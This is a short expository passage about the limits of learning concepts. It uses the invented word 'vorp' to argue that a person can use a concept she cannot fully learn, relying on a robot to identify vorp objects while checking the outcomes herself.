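But more time would not make every concept learnable. Four yes/no features give 16 kinds of object, and the owner could memorise which kinds are vorp even if they followed no pattern. Sixteen features give 65,536 kinds. If no short rule described the vorp ones, she would have to remember a huge list, and having a new word for it would not make it easier to remember.

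She could still use the word without learning the whole concept, as patients use the name of a disease that only a doctor can diagnose. If she knew that vorp objects had survived the dishwasher, she could ask the robot to load only those. She would depend on the robot to identify them, but she could check whether they came out intact.
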